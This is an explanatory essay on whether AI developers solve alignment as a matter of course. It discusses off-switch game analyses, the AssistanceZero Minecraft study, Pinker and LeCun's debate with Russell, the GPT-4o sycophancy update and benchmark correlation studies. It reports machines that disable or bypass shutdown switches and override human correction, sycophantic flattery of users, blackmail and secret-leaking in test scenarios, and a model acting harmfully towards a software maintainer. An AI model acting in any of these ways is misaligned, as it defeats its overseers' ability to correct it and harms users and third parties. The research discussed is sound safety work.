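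The result assumes that the machine's only goal is the person's good, that its probabilities are right, that the person knows the value of the action, and that waiting does no harm. It also assumes that the machine can learn about the objective only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a machine with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

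Human error is sometimes a good reason for a machine not to defer to people. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not give its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the mathematics to any pattern of machine belief and human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on five statistics. However, a machine with mistaken beliefs may also refuse to let a competent adult switch it off.

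Suppose an action has a 0.6 chance of turning out well and a 0.4 chance of turning out badly, but the machine's starting estimate (its prior) that it will turn out well is 0.99, and the person errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. Acting is actually worth −2 and deferring 5.3, so the machine overrides the person when it needs correcting.

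*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates the objection with a programming error. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have got a sign wrong, so that the machine counts the −50 as +54. The faulty machine therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, both of which beat 1. It is still uncertain which value applies, but it assigns no probability to the programming error, so nothing the person says will change its choice. The disaster happens in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it.

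Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores that too. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut the machine down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine that can bypass the switch will do so, and the average turns negative again. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small module that engineers can verify rather than on the machine's whole model of human values.

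*The Off-Switch Game* replies that designers must represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and one with too little confidence will be useless. This advice is sound but mostly restates the problem, since Carey's programmers didn't know they had made a mistake. Milli and colleagues proposed that a machine follow orders for a trial period while checking whether its model predicts them. Carey answers that such a check catches some errors but leaves the machine incorrigible with respect to the rest. It seems best to have both a well-specified assistance game, which removes the machine's reason to get around the switch, and a hard-coded switch, which covers at least some of the cases in which the specification is wrong.

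### An assistant in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with fewer than twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell also co-authored, moved to a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and starts to build it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, while the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each wrong block.

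A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers noted that this could be dangerous because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose an action.

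The assistant trained with a simulated builder based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Working alone, the simulated builder took about 245 actions to finish 90% of a house. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions and finished 93%, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, a method developers also use early in training chatbots, saved the builder only about four actions.

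Real people then built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert, and needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to correction. When a builder broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others like them.

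This is good evidence for Russell's claim that alignment can be part of making AI work, because the assistant was useful only once it could work out what somebody wanted. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the assistant had no off switch to disable and the penalty for a wrong block was one point. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare their method with the full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind most chatbots, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. They judged it hard to apply because nobody can easily say whether a single step to the left was helpful.

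They do suggest how to train a chatbot this way. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant doesn't know, and a second would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the user would still score badly with the judge, so it would have less reason to deceive and more reason to ask what the user meant. However, the judge would need to be right about what the user wanted, and the simulated user would need to behave like a real one. Russell said in 2024 that assistance games were not ready to replace ChatGPT, and that researchers still had to understand, among other things, the irrationality of real people.

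## Do AI developers solve alignment as a matter of course?

Russell once told an interviewer that "no one talks about building bridges that don't fall down", because people just call it building bridges. Steven Pinker quotes the line to him in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020) and concludes that if avoiding disaster is part of ordinary AI engineering, competent engineers will do it without anyone warning them.

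Pinker compares AI development to car design, where engineers want to get from A to B quickly but also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He says the disaster stories assume designers who would give a machine one vague goal and control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first. He also doesn't expect machines to protect themselves, since his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who directed AI research at Facebook, similarly says that AI won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies to both that a machine doesn't need this instinct to protect itself, because it can't finish its task if it is switched off.

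Russell also thinks the number of goals the designers supply makes no difference. A thousand goals still define one ranking of possible futures, and the machine may sacrifice anything the list leaves out. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would object if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He doesn't trust testing to catch these omissions either. Intel checked the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a bug. Testers of an AI system would have to anticipate everything it might do in the world.

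Russell's main reply to Pinker is that a safety culture consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. For example, a nuclear engineer asks what happens if the molten sodium in one set of pipes meets the water in another, and the designers change the plant. On this view, the people warning about AI are doing the work that Pinker relies on, so he can't cite that work as a reason for them to stop.

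The two disagree less than this suggests. Pinker favours anticipating failures, and Russell doesn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity, partly because he expects early warnings. Pinker complains that far-fetched scenarios take talent away from problems like climate change and pandemics, and can frighten people away from a useful technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.

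Pinker's car example is weaker than it looks. Drivers want brakes, but a catalytic converter mostly protects other people's lungs, and American carmakers fitted them widely only from the 1975 models, to meet federal emission limits. Pinker comes close to conceding the general point when Russell compares the fossil fuel industry to a machine with a bad objective. He replies that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage it does to others. That explanation is good, and it could apply to AI companies too.

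### Jet engines and click-through

LeCun compares AI to jet engines. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that engineers made jet engines reliable through decades of refinement, without a general theory of engine safety. He said engine makers have no separate safety group because a better engine is also a safer one, and he expects AI to develop the same way. This is close to Russell's wish that people make safe AI instead of making AI safe. But LeCun thinks developers will do this by improving their systems step by step, while Russell thinks they must abandon the standard model.

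In *Which Future?*, Michael Nielsen (2026), a physicist who also wrote a book on neural networks, reports that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years. He attributes this to the kind of failure involved. When three De Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, broke up in mid-air in the 1950s, nobody could miss the crashes or doubt whose aircraft they were, and the company strengthened the cabin. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what one change he would make if he could make any. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer but which passengers hate.

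Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety. It works well when a failure hurts customers immediately and they can tell what caused it, but badly when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or falls on other people, as with a polluted river.

Russell's favourite counterexample comes from Facebook, LeCun's employer. By Russell's account, LeCun told him on Facebook that only a very foolish developer would give a powerful system the wrong goal and release it to the world. Russell asked whether he meant something like optimising click-through, the rate at which people click on what they see. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when Russell asked why, said it was the incorrect objective.

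LeCun could fairly answer that Facebook found the mistake and changed the objective, which is what refinement means. But Facebook changed it only after using it worldwide. An airline knows something is wrong when a plane crashes, whereas a bad feed may appear on the company's charts as more clicks.

### What developers have fixed

The best historical evidence for Pinker and LeCun's view is an OpenAI study, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was good at continuing a text but often did not do what the user asked. The study describes the remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by people. It then trained a second model to predict how people would rank the first model's answers, and used those predictions as the score in further training.

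The resulting models were called InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to do this, since a model that doesn't follow its users' instructions is hard to sell. Nielsen adds an earlier example of such an incentive, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which embarrassed the company in 2016 by picking up racial slurs from Twitter users. The fusion comparison works for failures like these. But the InstructGPT study also found that when users asked for toxic text, the InstructGPT models produced more of it than GPT-3 did, because they had become better at doing what users wanted.

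Developers can now automate some of the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents at Anthropic, another leading developer, to work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is encouraging for LeCun because it suggests that refinement could become fast and cheap. But the agents had a measure of each failure to work against, and developers can measure only the failures they know about.

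### An update that passed its tests

Even a kind of failure that developers know about can reach users. One example is sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

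OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. It did well on automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the good results from the evaluations and the user trial. It traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that was keeping sycophancy down.

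This follows the same pattern as Russell's click-through example, with approval in place of clicks. OpenAI was training partly for users' approval, so a trial that asked whether users approved could hardly reveal the problem. In LeCun's favour, the company noticed the problem within days and explained it publicly. It could do that because the flattery was blatant. A model that flattered people slightly less might have stayed in use for much longer.

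Some failures also harm people who never chose to use the product. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and it acted harmfully towards a real software project and its maintainer.

### Does safety rise with capability?

Individual cases can't settle whether safety generally improves as AI does. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for a pattern across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. Then they ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means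 it is reversed.

| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −42.8% |
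| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. So by this measure, the first three benchmarks test capability as much as the capability tests do. Ren and colleagues found the same for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined. They warn that a company could train a bigger model, watch these scores rise and advertise the result as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

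The Brier score, one of their examples, shows how this happens. It is a common measure of calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. One that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate one gets the better score. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

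The results at the top of the table support Pinker and LeCun. If a benchmark measures something worth having and scores on it rise with capability, developers will probably raise those scores anyway, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. The results at the bottom are evidence against expecting every kind of safety to improve this way. The weapons result is unsurprising, since knowing more about biology is a capability. But more capable models were also more sycophantic, even though they were better at recognising moral considerations. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability, while scores on tests of conduct may not.

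They also quote Russell's 2014 passage about optimising a function of *n* variables, and classify it as one of the "dubious intuitive arguments" for working on alignment. They object that such verbal arguments, on either side, are a poor guide to which benchmarks will rise with capability. That seems right, but Russell wasn't predicting benchmark scores. They accept that if the failures he worries about do persist in more capable systems, existing alignment benchmarks don't measure them well.

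Later studies have made the benchmarks themselves look less reliable. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

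Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents. In one benchmark, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

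Wang and colleagues also found that models with higher general-knowledge scores were better at completing tasks (a correlation of +0.60). In fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or leak secrets, those with higher scores seemed to behave worse in a sample of 21 models (−0.44), but the correlation was only −0.16 with 40 models, and the samples are too small to say whether the link is real. The share of decisions that involved blackmail or leaking ranged from 1% for o3-mini to 85% for Mistral-Large. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. This weakly supports the idea that safety depends on what developers choose to work on as well as on how capable their models are.

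### How much research is about safety?

If AI researchers had taken on alignment as fusion researchers took on confinement, their publications should reflect it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. It counted articles that a classifier labeled as being about AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

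The figure stops around the time ChatGPT appeared, and it counts only articles, so it leaves out unpublished work at the companies, where much of the effort now goes. A low share also doesn't prove neglect. If safety were part of ordinary AI research, much of it would appear in papers that never mention the word, just as a paper on jet engine design may make engines safer without saying so. But Ren and colleagues' results suggest that some papers with "safety" in the title are really about capability. So although 2% is a reasonable estimate of how much research was labeled as safety, it is a poor measure of how much of the problem researchers were solving.

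### When alignment helps too much

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that developers' ordinary success at aligning their models could be dangerous. Companies do this work largely because customers, journalists and governments like the results. Better products then bring faster progress, so Nielsen argues that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds up the arrival of catastrophic capabilities.

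Nielsen is concerned about dangerous discoveries as well as machines that escape control. He thinks a deep understanding of nature can be used for good or ill, so an AI that helps biologists design better treatments will also help people make dangerous discoveries. He expects that safeguards on one model won't prevent this for long, because somebody else will remove them or build a model without them. He cites a research group that spent a few hundred dollars on extra training and made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches that can't start a dangerous fire. Societies instead deal with fire through building materials, alarms and inspections, on which the United States was spending over $300 billion a year by 2014.

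This objection is particularly awkward for Russell because it gets stronger the better his fusion comparison fits. Better confinement brings a working reactor closer, so if alignment is part of AI in the same way, progress on alignment is also progress on AI. The Minecraft assistant, for example, became more useful because it was better at working out what the builder wanted.

Some researchers who developed training with human feedback reply that they sped up AI development very little. They argue that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback sooner or later. In their view, holding it back would have led people to underestimate their systems until capabilities caught up more suddenly. They add that researchers need a working basic method before they can study how it fails, such as when a model learns to mislead the people who rate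 it. Nielsen finds this defence thoughtful but unconvincing. The InstructGPT result gives his view some support, because the method let a small model beat one over a hundred times its size, which was plainly worth a lot to the company that had it.

A stronger reply is that the dangers Nielsen describes in his 2025 essay don't remove the need for alignment. One reader of the essay pointed out that AI systems could cause a catastrophe without inventing anything, if people had put them in charge of enough robots and infrastructure. Better defences against engineered viruses wouldn't prevent that. Nielsen still wants technical work on preventing AI systems from going rogue, as one part of a larger effort to make the world harder to destroy.

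So his objection is strongest against alignment work that makes a product more pleasant to use. Companies will pay for that work anyway, and it does the most to speed up sales. The objection is much weaker against work on failures that customers don't notice or that harm people other than customers. Such work adds little to a product's appeal, and the market is least likely to supply it.
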